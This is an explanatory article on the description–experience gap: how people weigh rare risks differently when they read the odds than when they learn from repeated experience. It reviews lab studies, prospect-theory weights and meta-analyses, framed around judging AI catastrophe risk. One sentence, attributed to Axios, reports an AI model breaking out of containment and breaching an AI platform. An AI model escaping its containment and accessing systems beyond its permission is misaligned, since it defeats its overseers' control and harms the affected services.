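# The description–experience gap and the judgment of rare catastrophic risks, including those of AI

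## Two ways of learning about a rare danger

The description–experience gap is a difference in how people treat unlikely events, depending on how they learned about them. People who read that an option carries a small chance of a bad outcome tend to choose as if that chance were larger than it is, while people who have tried the option many times, and have mostly seen nothing bad happen, tend to choose as if it were smaller. Erev describes this second attitude as "it won't happen to me" in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. Psychologists have studied the gap since the early 2000s, mostly with small gambles on a computer screen, which let them give two people the same risk and vary only how each learns about it.

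An office worker has used an AI chatbot every day for two years to draft letters and check spreadsheets. She has occasionally found mistakes in its answers but has never come to serious harm. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about a quarter of them use chatbots daily. But she also reads the news. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on 272 experts' judgments of 24 risks from AI. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Events with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. Perhaps she looked for a firmer answer and did not find one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence is still too thin to determine reliably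 whether the abilities of today's systems would grow into a risk of losing control over them. A summary of that report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that some experts call such a loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to worry about.

She has experienced some seven hundred days without a disaster and has read a few paragraphs about one that could happen. Do the uneventful days lower her sense of the danger? If so, is she making a mistake or learning from good evidence? And does the reading raise her sense of the danger enough to offset that effect? The first and third questions are about psychology. The second is about what a safe record can prove, and it would remain open even if psychologists fully understood how people react to such a record.

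### Description and experience

A *decision from description* is a choice based on stated outcomes and probabilities, or on a written or spoken account of them. A *decision from experience* is a choice based on outcomes the person has observed, with no stated probabilities. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the distinction with ordinary cases. Someone who reads a weather forecast or the leaflet in a box of pills can make a decision from description. People deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street usually have no such summary and must rely on what has happened before.

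Their main case was a doctor and a parent who disagree about a vaccination. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, worked it out for the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The parent of a first child has no experience of the matter and reads the list of side effects, which includes a seizure with fever in 2 to 16 of every 10,000 vaccinated children. The doctor can read the same list, but also remembers a long row of children who were fine. How long would the row have to be before it included a seizure? If the rate is 2 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one seizure in n vaccinations is

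1 − (1 − 0.0002)^n

and this reaches one half only at 3,466 vaccinations, and 99% at 23,024. A doctor who has given a thousand of these injections has about an 82% chance of never having met the side effect at all. The two can therefore disagree without either of them having a fact wrong. For the parent the seizure is an item on a short list, while for the doctor it is something that does not happen on a working day.

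Hertwig and Wulff use "description" broadly, for words, numbers and images alike. A description need not contain a probability, as in "Secondhand smoke damages your health." Only description can tell people about things that have not happened yet or that nobody will ever live through. So far, the office worker can learn about an AI catastrophe with a million deaths only in this way. Experience, which Hertwig and Wulff define as the process and result of living through events, can teach people about far fewer things, but they learn from it with little effort and tend to find their own experience convincing.

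Hertwig and Wulff treat description and experience as the ends of a continuum. A story keeps more of the original event than a statistic does, and it is an open question how far watching someone else's misfortune has the same effect as suffering one's own. Axios, for instance, mentions an OpenAI model that had broken out of containment the week before and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. The engineers who dealt with the breach experienced it, while an office worker who reads about it has a description of a real event, which is closer to experience than a forecast is but still far from it.

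### Expected value and decision weight

To say that someone gives a rare danger too much or too little weight, one needs a standard of how much it deserves. The usual standard in this research is *expected value*, the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose option A has a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise no loss, while option B is a certain loss of 3 points. The expected value of A is 0.1 × (−32) = −3.2, and the expected value of B is −3. B is slightly better, but anyone who chooses A will lose nothing nine times out of ten.

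People do not reliably choose by expected value, which multiplies each amount by its probability. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, keeps the multiplication but replaces the amount with a subjective value and the probability with a *decision weight*. The decision weight is the influence that an outcome has on a choice, and it can differ from the outcome's probability. Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices rather than asking for them, so they often write that a person chooses "as if" a 1% chance of a loss were a 4% chance, whatever she would say the chance is.

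Tversky and Kahneman (1992) made the inference as follows. They showed 25 graduate students one gamble at a time, each beside a series of sure amounts, and had them say for every amount whether they preferred it or the gamble. The point at which a student switched gave the sure amount that was worth as much to that student as the gamble. From many such points Tversky and Kahneman estimated a curve that turns probabilities into weights. For losses it is

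w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

where 0.69 is the median across the students. (For gains the median was 0.61, which bends the curve a little more.) If g were 1, the weight would simply equal the probability. With g below 1, small probabilities receive more weight than their size, and moderate and large ones receive less.

A loss with probability 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.04. Raising 0.01 to the power 0.69 gives about 0.042, and raising 0.99 to the same power gives about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69, and dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives the weight. The loss therefore has as much influence as a 1-in-25 loss should have. The same calculation for option A above turns its 10% into a weight of 0.17. If every point lost hurts equally, A now looks like a loss of 5.4 rather than 3.2, and B, at 3, is the obvious choice.

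The figure of 0.04 is only an illustration. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.01 lies outside that range. Their own data at 0.01 are uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, but a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of only $3. If the value of a loss is proportional to its dollar amount, these answers imply weights of 0.035 and 0.015. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether, so it would be wrong to extend the curve to predict how the office worker will react to a stated chance of one in a million.

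### Three experimental set-ups

In a typical experiment on description, participants read the outcomes and probabilities of two options, choose once, and often never learn the result. To study experience, researchers hide the same two options behind two unmarked buttons. Each time a participant presses a button, the computer draws one outcome at random according to that option's probabilities. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) describes three versions of this design.

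The first is free sampling before one choice (the "sampling paradigm"). Participants press either button as often as they like, in any order, and see an outcome each time without winning or losing anything. When they feel they know enough, they pick one button and receive a single draw that counts. Because they decide how much evidence to collect, two people with the same pair of options can see quite different outcomes before the final choice.

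In repeated choice with "partial feedback", participants have no practice phase and see only the outcome of the button they press. They win or lose something with every press, so they have to divide their presses between finding out which button is better and using the one they already believe is better. Someone who gives up on a button early learns nothing more about it, even if its early outcomes were bad luck.

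Repeated choice with feedback on both options ("full feedback") removes that difficulty. After each press, the screen shows what the chosen button paid and what the other would have paid. Participants can therefore see the risky option's outcomes for a hundred rounds without ever choosing it.

Of the three, the office worker's two years look most like repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option. Each day brings her some benefit and one more observation, and she never sees how the day would have gone without the chatbot. The large difference is that she has read about the bad outcome, whereas a participant who has only pressed buttons doesn't know it exists until it is drawn. Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four states of knowledge about a risk (description only, experience only, both, and neither), and she has both. Experiments that compare pure description with pure experience can show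 which way each source is likely to shift her judgment, but not how she will combine them.

### Underweighting and underestimation

People *underweight* an event when they choose as if it were less likely than it is, and *overweight* it when they choose as if it were more likely. They *underestimate* its probability when the number they give is too low, and *overestimate* it when the number is too high.

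People can overestimate the chance of a rare event and still give it too little weight in their choices. Suppose that 2 in 100 hard drives of some model fail each year, and that an owner puts the chance at 5 in 100 but never makes a backup, although a backup would cost her far less than 2% of what her files are worth to her. She overestimates the chance of failure and underweights it when she chooses not to back up. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, reported this combination in the laboratory, though Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, dispute that the beliefs and the choices conflict. If an interviewer asks the office worker for the odds of an AI catastrophe, her answer is an estimate, but whether she lets an AI agent manage her bank account is a choice,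 and one cannot safely infer either from the other.

"Underweighting" also does not necessarily imply faulty reasoning. Hertwig and Wulff stress that it is measured against the event's true probability, not how often the person saw the event. Someone who draws ten times from option A has about a 35% chance of never seeing the loss of 32. If she then prefers A, researchers will count her choice as consistent with underweighting, even though she may have weighed everything she saw correctly. Whether people also misjudge the samples they have is a separate question.

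### How rare is "rare"?

In these experiments, a *rare event* is an outcome with a probability of 0.2 or less. When Hertwig and colleagues introduced this cut-off, they said they had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig agreed in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), and added that there is no evidence that people treat a probability of 0.19 differently from one of 0.21.

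Most people would not call a one-in-five chance rare, and the hazards that make the subject important are far less likely. Hertwig and colleagues put the chance of a seizure after the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine at about 1 in 14,000, which is 2,800 times smaller than one in five. The stakes are also lower in the laboratory, where a participant can lose some points or a little money.

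With AI, it is also hard to decide what counts as one trial. The experts' 10% over five years would qualify as a rare event in the laboratory sense, though not an especially rare one. But the office worker experiences days, not a series of five-year periods that she can compare. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over five years (a simplification, since the systems keep changing), it comes to roughly 1 in 17,000 per day. A participant who pressed a button with those odds once every second would need more than three hours to have an even chance of seeing the bad outcome.

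## The gap in laboratory choices

In an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen, and the other half learned about them by sampling the options as often as they liked before choosing once. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the description and 28% of those who sampled.

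Psychologists had reason to find this surprising, because most of what they knew about risky choice came from people who had read the odds. Hertwig and colleagues mention a literature search by Weber, Shafir and Blais that found 226 choices between a gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value, all made by participants working from a description.

### Six problems

Each student in Haifa worked through three of six problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each form. The expected values of the two options in a problem never differed by more than 0.2 points. The students received $4.50 for showing up and 2 cents for each point they won when they played out their choices at the end. The table gives the share of each group that chose the option with the higher expected value.

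| Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Rare event | Chose the higher, from description | Chose the higher, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure gain of 3 | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
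| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure gain of 3 | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a 10% chance of losing 32 has a weight of 0.17, which makes the certain loss of 3 the better choice. The gamble looks better only if the weight is below 3/32, or about 0.094. Most of the students who sampled therefore chose as if the 10% chance were less than 9.4%, though possibly only slightly less.

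In the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the rare event is winning nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives the 80% chance a weight of only about 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for winning nothing, almost twice its probability. The gamble then seems worth about 2.4 points, and 64% of the people who read the odds preferred the sure 3. Among those who sampled, 88% took the gamble. The sure 3 is more attractive only if the weight of winning nothing exceeds 0.25, so a person who weights that chance accurately, at 0.20, will also take the gamble. The 88% result alone therefore doesn't prove that those who sampled underweighted the rare event.

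In the choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3, the rare event is a prize. The same curve turns 2.5% into about 0.09 and 25% into about 0.29, which makes the first option worth about 2.9 points and the second about 0.9. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because 2.5% lies below the range where the formula fits well. The 32 was chosen by 64% of the readers but only 12% of the samplers. If the 25% chance is weighted correctly at 0.25, lowering the weight of the 2.5% chance from 0.025 to just under 0.0234 is enough to reverse the preference.

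The students who sampled took more risk than the readers when the rare event was a heavy loss, and less when it was a large win. For example, four fifths of the students who sampled preferred a sure 3 to a 10% chance of 32. Outside the laboratory, people have a reason to buy both insurance and lottery tickets if they give rare events too much weight, and to buy neither if they give them too little.

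The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. Every difference was in the direction that underweighting from experience would produce, and all but one, for the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, were statistically significant. But each group had only 25 people, so the experiment is much better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is. For the choice about losing 32, for example, the 36-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 62 points.

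### When every press counts

Hertwig and colleagues took their six problems from Barron and Erev's (2003) *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. In that study, participants chose repeatedly across 400 presses, with feedback on the option they chose. On average, they chose an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two options to people in 1979, only 20% chose the gamble.

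But the two groups also differed in how often they chose. Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose once, while Barron and Erev's chose hundreds of times, and a person who expects to play a slightly favourable gamble 400 times can reasonably care less about one bad draw. To rule out that explanation, Hertwig and colleagues let participants sample freely and then make a single choice. Their results closely resembled Barron and Erev's, with a correlation of 0.93 across the problems, and they concluded that experience rather than repetition was responsible.

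The majorities in the feedback study were smaller, though. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, lists the study's results for each problem. Participants took the gamble on losing 32 in 60% of choices, compared with 72% in Haifa, and the 2.5% chance of winning 32 in 30%, compared with 12%. Blavatskyy suggests that random exploratory presses may have diluted the preferences.

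Barron and Erev also found that experience can reverse the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to give extra weight to a certain outcome. The Haifa data show the same reversal. One choice was between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, and another divided both probabilities by four, giving a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. The share of readers choosing the 4 rose from 36% in the first choice to 64% in the second, as one would expect if certainty had made the 3 more attractive. Among the samplers, it fell from 88% to 44%. Underweighting of rare events accounts for the fall, because the rare event in the first choice is the gamble paying nothing, while in the second it is winning the 4, so neglecting it makes the gamble less attractive.

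Blavatskyy shows that a cruder rule than weighing probabilities predicts the majority choice in every problem: pick the option that is more likely to pay better than the other. A 10% chance of losing 32 turns out better than a certain loss of 3 nine times out of ten, so someone following the rule takes the risk. Between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, each option beats the other 20% of the time, and the choices split 51% to 49%. In the other five problems, the rule matches what most samplers in Haifa chose. Someone using it would ignore the size of the loss, and would run a 10% risk of losing 32,000 as readily as a 10% risk of losing 32. The rule explains majority choices, not individual ones, and when a majority is near 60%, many people chose otherwise. Still, "underweighting" describes a pattern in the choices, and a person can produce that pattern without having any probability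 in mind.

### The size of the gap across studies

Wulff and colleagues collected the raw data from 28 articles that used free sampling. Their 80 data sets contain 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people. To measure the gap, they kept only the data sets that had a comparable description group, let participants decide when to stop sampling, and included no intervention meant to shrink the gap. That left 33 to 35 data sets, depending on how they scored the choices.

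They measured the gap in two ways. In the simpler method, they found the rarest event in each pair of options. If the event was bad, they counted choosing the option that contained it as underweighting, and if it was good, they counted choosing the other option. The gap is the share of such choices among people who sampled minus the share among people who read descriptions. In the other method, they used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory to predict what a person who overweights rare events would choose. The gap is how much more often the readers chose the predicted option than the samplers did.

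The methods gave the same prediction for 67% of the decisions from experience. They can disagree when, for example, a person chooses between a 10% chance of winning 10 points and a sure gain of 3. Under the simpler method, anyone who takes the 3 counts as underweighting the prize. But the prospect-theory curve gives the prize a weight of about 0.19, which makes the gamble worth only about 1.9 points, so that method treats taking the 3 as consistent with overweighting. The methods can also disagree when both options contain an unlikely event, as with a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. The simpler method considers only the 20% chance, while the prospect-theory method considers both, and Wulff and colleagues think it may suit such pairs better.

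The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points by the simpler method, and 21 of 33 data sets showed it in the expected direction. It averaged 13.4 points by the prospect-theory method, with 29 of 35 data sets in the expected direction. Both averages are far below the 36 points found in Haifa.

Much of the variation depends on whether one option is safe, meaning that it has only one possible outcome. The gap was 19.7 points by the simpler method and 20.1 by the other when one option was safe, but 2.1 and 7.5 points when both were risky. (Hertwig and Wulff's later summary of the meta-analysis gives 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 without.) This difference did not appear in the Haifa experiment, where the two problems without a safe option produced the same average gap as the four with one.

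Wulff and colleagues suggest that the small gap in choices between two risky options has more to do with the options offered than with psychology. Both options may contain a rare event, and if people underweight both events, the effects can cancel. By their count, 40% of these choices could not have revealed a gap, because overweighting and underweighting predicted the same choice. Only 13% of the choices with a safe option had that defect. The small figure also rests on less varied evidence than the number of choices suggests, since two research projects supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options.

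For an ordinary harm, such as a chatbot's mistake in a letter to a client, the office worker has something close to a safe option, because she can write the letter herself. She has no such option for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because it could affect her even if she had never used a chatbot. The 20-point figure comes from people who could avoid the bad outcome by pressing the other button.

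### Rarer events and other conditions

The gap was also larger for rarer events. Among pairs with a safe option, it was 23.5 points when the rarest event had a probability of up to about 15%, and 17 or 18 points when that event was more likely. Wulff and colleagues report that rarity mattered only when one option was safe, but their breakdown also shows a difference between pairs of risky options. For those pairs, the simpler method gave a gap of 6.7 points for the rarer events and slightly below zero for the others. For events with a probability of 5% or lower, Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points across both kinds of pair.

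These data don't justify extending the trend to predict a very large gap for hazards of one in a million. The rarest event in the Haifa experiment had a probability of 2.5%, so it turns up on average once in 40 draws. At the odds of a real catastrophe, hardly anyone who samples will ever see the event, and people who read a tiny probability may neglect it instead of inflating it, as Tversky and Kahneman warned. If so, both groups would ignore the danger and there would be no gap between them.

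Wulff and colleagues also made a smaller comparison of nine data sets on repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option, the set-up nearest to the office worker's. The average gap was 21.4 points by the simpler method and 18.6 by the other. Both averages were much larger than under free sampling, but 86% of these choices included a safe option, compared with 28% under free sampling. Among pairs with a safe option and a rarer event, both set-ups produced gaps of more than 20 points. Results varied widely across the nine data sets, with a gap of 39 points in one and slightly below zero in another.

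Wulff and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on whether participants received a bonus tied to their choices. This weakens the suspicion that people sample carelessly when nothing is at stake, although the bonuses were small and nobody risked a large loss. In the few studies that recorded the order of the problems, the gap shrank somewhat as participants worked through them. Problems with losses produced larger gaps than problems with gains under the prospect-theory method, but not under the simpler one, so it is unclear whether the difference is real.

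### Are studies without a gap missing?

An average of published results will be too high if researchers don't publish studies that found no effect. Wulff and colleagues checked for this with a *funnel plot*, which plots each data set's gap against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely and large ones narrowly, but both should fall evenly on either side of the average. If the small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel will have fewer points.

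Wulff and colleagues found a small asymmetry in the funnel under both scoring methods. They then used "trim and fill", which estimates how many studies are missing, adds artificial ones until the funnel is symmetrical, and recalculates the average. The correction did not change their conclusions, though it relies on a guess about unseen studies based on the shape of the visible ones. It is also reassuring that they asked researchers for unpublished data and included an unpublished replication of the Haifa experiment. They had the impression that journals were willing to publish results on both sides, because other researchers had disputed the gap from early on.

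Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, pooled data to test whether people who learn about gambles from experience differ from those who read descriptions in *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They found no credible difference, but could not rule one out because few studies have used gambles that mix gains and losses. The gap for rare events would remain either way, since it also appears in problems where nobody can lose anything.

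### What 20 percentage points means

A gap of 20 points means that if 100 people choose from description and another 100 choose from experience, about 20 more in the second group will make the choice that counts as underweighting. It does not mean that anyone's estimate of the danger has fallen by 20 points, or by a fifth. No student in Haifa changed their mind either, since one group read descriptions and a different group sampled outcomes.

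The size of the gap also depends on how evenly matched the options are. Suppose that readers give a 10% chance of losing 32 a weight of 0.17 and that samplers give it a weight of 0.05. If the alternative is a certain loss of 3, all the readers will take the certain loss and all the samplers will gamble, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If the certain loss is only 1, gambling makes sense only for someone whose weight is below 1/32, or about 0.03, so both groups take the certain loss. If it is 6, both groups gamble. The gap disappears in both cases, even though the weights haven't changed. Real people vary more than this, so real gaps fall between the extremes, but experimenters have mostly chosen pairs in which a modest change in weight can change the decision. Outside the laboratory, a precaution may be so cheap or so expensive that people who give the danger too little weight make the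 same choice as people who give it too much.

Nor does a gap between the groups reveal whether the samplers underweighted the rare event or merely overweighted it less than the readers did.

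## Why rare events lose weight in experience

The simplest reason for ignoring a rare event is never having seen it. As in the vaccination example, the chance of missing an event of probability p in n independent draws is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of never seeing a 10% event is 48% after seven draws, 12% after 20 and almost zero after 100. For a 0.1% event, it is still 90% after 100 draws.

### Small samples

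People who do see the event can still get a wrong idea of how common it is. Suppose that 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, so that the expected number of losses is two. The binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k losses:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

About 122 of the 1,000 people will see no loss, 270 will see one, 285 will see two, and 323 will see more. So 392 people see fewer losses than expected, and 323 see more. The average is still two because nobody can see fewer than zero losses, while a few people see five or six. Sampling error therefore doesn't bias the group's average, but more people get a sample that understates the risk than one that overstates it, and the samples that overstate it are further off on average.

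The lopsidedness of the distribution, its skewness, is

(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p))

which is 0.6 in this example. It doubles to 1.2 with only five draws, and rises to 2.2 with 20 draws and a probability of 0.01. Wulff and colleagues conclude that most people will see a rare outcome less often than expected in any finite sample. That is slightly too strong, since 392 out of 1,000 is not a majority. With seven draws, 52% of people see the 10% loss at least once, which is more than the 0.7 times they should expect. But the statement holds comfortably for rarer events. At a probability of 0.01, 82% of people who draw 20 times see nothing.

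In the studies of free sampling that Wulff and colleagues collected, people drew a median of 20 times across both options. When one option was safe, the median was 14, or about seven draws per option if people divided them evenly. In 36% of 40,246 trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2011) reports a higher rate for the Haifa experiment, where 44% of the samples did not contain the rare event. On average across the problems, 78% of the students saw it less often than its probability implied.

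People stop drawing early even though each draw is free and takes only a few seconds. One reason may be that small samples make a choice look easier than it is. In one experiment Hertwig mentions, with a median of 15 draws, the averages people saw for the two options typically differed by 2 points, although the expected values typically differed by only 0.125. Someone who sees a difference that large has little reason to keep drawing. People draw more when more is at stake. When Hau and colleagues, whose experiments Hertwig summarises, made the payoffs ten times as large as in Haifa, the median rose to 33 draws, compared with 11 in their first study.

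People's choices then closely follow what they saw. When the sample lacked one of the possible outcomes, 89% of choices went to the option with the higher observed average, and when the sample was complete, 66% did. Among people who read descriptions, only 55% of choices went to the option with the higher expected value. A sampler can choose by observed average without any notion of probability. She adds up what each button paid, divides by the number of presses and takes the button with the higher result, a rule that Hertwig calls the natural-mean heuristic.

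The rule gives erratic results for the choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. If one draw in ten is a loss, the gamble's average loss is 3.2 points per draw and the certain loss looks better, but if one in eleven is a loss, the average falls to 2.9 and the gamble looks better. The share of people who should gamble by this rule therefore jumps from 35% with ten draws to 70% with eleven. The jump is large because the two options have nearly equal expected values.

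### A few remembered cases

Missing evidence is only part of the explanation, because people can underweight rare events even after seeing them repeatedly. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared language models with 110 people. Each person made 100 choices in one of four tasks and saw the results of both options after each choice. In one task, the first option always paid 0. The second paid 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. Participants could expect to see about ten of these large losses, whichever option they chose. Even so, they chose the losing gamble 71% of the time, and they had improved only a little by the last 20 rounds. In another task, the gamble usually lost 1 point but had a 10% chance of paying 10. Participants chose it only 28% of the time, although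 it was the better option on average.

Participants lost only a tenth of a point per round by making this mistake, and people might be more careful if they stood to lose more. But these participants had seen the rare event repeatedly, so ignorance of it can't explain their choices.

Erev favours the explanation that people consult only a handful of past outcomes each time they choose, however many they have lived through. If someone recalls k outcomes at random, the chance that none of them is the rare event is (1 − p)^k. This is above one half as long as

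k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

If an event has a probability of 0.05, a person who recalls 13 or fewer outcomes is more likely than not to miss it. If the probability is 0.001, a person who recalls five outcomes will miss the event 99.5% of the time, since 0.999^5 = 0.995.

The formula does not include the length of the person's experience. If an operator has met about ten failures in 10,000 uses of a machine, and she thinks back to five random uses whenever she decides whether to take a precaution, she will almost always decide as if the machine had never failed. Real memory is not a random draw, though, and a failure that hurt someone would presumably come to mind more readily than the formula implies.

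Erev's main evidence is that models built on this assumption have done best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices. This is good evidence that people choose *as if* they relied on small samples, but weaker evidence that they actually recall five or ten particular experiences, because some other process could lead to the same choices.

### Recency

If people rely on a few cases, they probably rely on the most recent ones. A rare event is usually not among the last few outcomes, so a person who mostly remembers those will tend to neglect it.

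Hertwig describes a model of learning that makes this precise. After each draw, the person revises her estimate of an option's value:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest outcome, with w = (1/t)^φ

Here t is the number of draws so far, and φ (phi) sets how strongly recent outcomes count. If φ is 1, the estimate is the ordinary average, and after ten draws each outcome counts for a tenth. If φ is 0.5, the tenth outcome alone counts for 32%, while a loss on the second draw counts for less than 1%. But a person whose only loss came on the tenth draw will give it far too much weight. As with small samples, most people underweight the rare event and a few greatly overweight it.

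The evidence that people learn like this is mixed. In Haifa, the second half of the draws predicted students' choices better than the first half. But Wulff and colleagues reviewed 21 data sets that researchers had tested for order effects, and only ten showed recency. Nine showed no order effect, and two showed a greater influence of early outcomes.

They then reanalysed the raw data. When participants could stop drawing whenever they chose, later outcomes predicted the final choice better than earlier ones, by about 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on how one divides the sequence. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the order made no difference. Fading memory explains this difference poorly, because the fixed sequences were longer on average and should have led to more forgetting.

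Wulff and colleagues suggest that people may stop sampling when a draw decides their choice. The last draws will then agree with the choice, even if people remember every draw. (They also consider that people who are free to stop may re-evaluate the options after every draw, and they leave the question open.) But they point out that stopping for this reason cannot by itself make anyone underweight a rare event. Recency in free sampling may therefore contribute much less to the gap than researchers first thought.

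Simple recency fails more clearly in repeated choice. Erev reports that people respond least to a gamble's large loss three rounds after it and most 11 to 16 rounds after it, a pattern known as the wavy recency effect. If simple recency held, they would avoid the gamble right after the loss and then drift back.

His explanation is that people look for past moments that resemble the present one. Suppose a button's payoffs over 15 rounds have repeated the sequence −1, −1, −1, +2, ending with three −1s. The button has lost an average of 0.4 points per round, but most people would press it now because each earlier run of three −1s was followed by +2. They would be basing the decision on three of the 15 rounds, which is correct if the pattern is real.

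The same habit produces small samples even in a random gamble, where there is no pattern to find. Erev considers the 64th round of the gamble that loses 10 points with a 10% chance and otherwise pays 1. A person who has seen no loss in the last three rounds can look back on about 44 similar moments, and the chance that the gamble looks profitable over those is just under 50%. If she saw a loss three rounds ago, she has fewer than five similar moments, most of them harmless, and the chance rises to 59%, so a recent loss can make the gamble look better.

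### What remains without sampling error

Researchers have tried several ways to give samplers and readers the same information. Some studies paid people more to encourage more draws, or required many draws. Others had participants draw every item from a finite set without replacement, so that the observed frequencies exactly matched the true ones. In a "yoked" design, one participant samples and another reads a description of the frequencies the first one saw. The table gives the gaps that Wulff and colleagues list for each method.

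| Method | Sampling error | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher payments | Reduced | 13 |
| Large fixed samples, such as 100 draws | Reduced | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 |
| Large fixed samples drawn without replacement | Eliminated | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| Draws steered by the computer towards the true frequencies | Reduced or eliminated | 4.1 and 26.1 |
| Yoked descriptions | Eliminated | 4.8 and 10 |
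| Only those trials in which observed and true frequencies agreed | Largely eliminated | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points, higher than the overall average of 9.7, probably because several studies in the table reused the Haifa problems. Most of those problems have a safe option, which tends to produce a larger gap.

Comparisons within one research project are more informative. By Hertwig's figures, which use a slightly different measure, the gap in Hau and colleagues' studies fell from 27 points to 13 when people drew 33 times, and was 17 when they had to draw 100 times. In Ungemach and colleagues' project, it fell from 31 points to 15 when people drew 80 times and saw outcomes in exactly their true proportions. Sampling error therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap in these experiments.

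The small gaps in the yoked designs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small sample can make the choice trivial. If a sampler never saw the loss of 32, her partner reads about a choice between a certain 0 and a certain loss of 3. Both will choose the 0, so no gap appears. Hau and colleagues had samplers choose after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws, each with a yoked partner. The partners chose alike after five draws but differently after 50.

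Wulff and colleagues avoided the problem by searching their collection for trials in which the observed frequency fell within 10% of the true one. They found 3,681, and a gap appeared in five of the six problems that had enough such trials to analyse separately. These trials are only 9% of the total, though, and they are not a random sample, because people who draw more are more likely to see accurate frequencies.

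Someone who samples outcomes knows less than someone who reads a description, even when the sample matches the true frequencies exactly. The reader knows that the loss of 3 is certain. Someone who has pressed that button ten times and lost 3 each time knows only that nothing else has happened yet. If the other button has produced two different outcomes, she may suspect that this one can too. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, cite Glöckner and colleagues (2016) in noting that some apparent neglect of a real rare event could be worry that the sure option also has a rare outcome.

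### Underweighting or less overweighting?

Suppose a student sees a loss in one draw out of 20 when its true probability is 10%. If she then chooses as if the probability were 7%, she underweights the true probability but overweights the 5% she saw. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that this happened in Haifa. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) recount the argument that the usual curve for described gambles, which overweights small probabilities, explains the group's choices well if one replaces the true probabilities with the frequencies the students observed. On this view, people who learn from experience weigh rare events the same way as people who read descriptions, but they see too few of them.

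Later attempts to estimate the weights directly have produced conflicting results. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. Another three found overweighting that was weaker than in descriptions, one found nearly accurate weights, and two were inconclusive. In one case, two teams analysed the same data and came to opposite conclusions. Glöckner and colleagues found the reverse of the usual gap in three experiments, with more overweighting after experience than after description.

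Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kinds of options studied. In the meta-analysis, most of the choices between two risky options came from two studies, one of them by Glöckner and colleagues. Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to the whole collection and found that people learning from experience weighted rare events roughly accurately if one option was safe, but overweighted them if both were risky. They advise caution about this result because most of the data sets were not designed for estimating weights.

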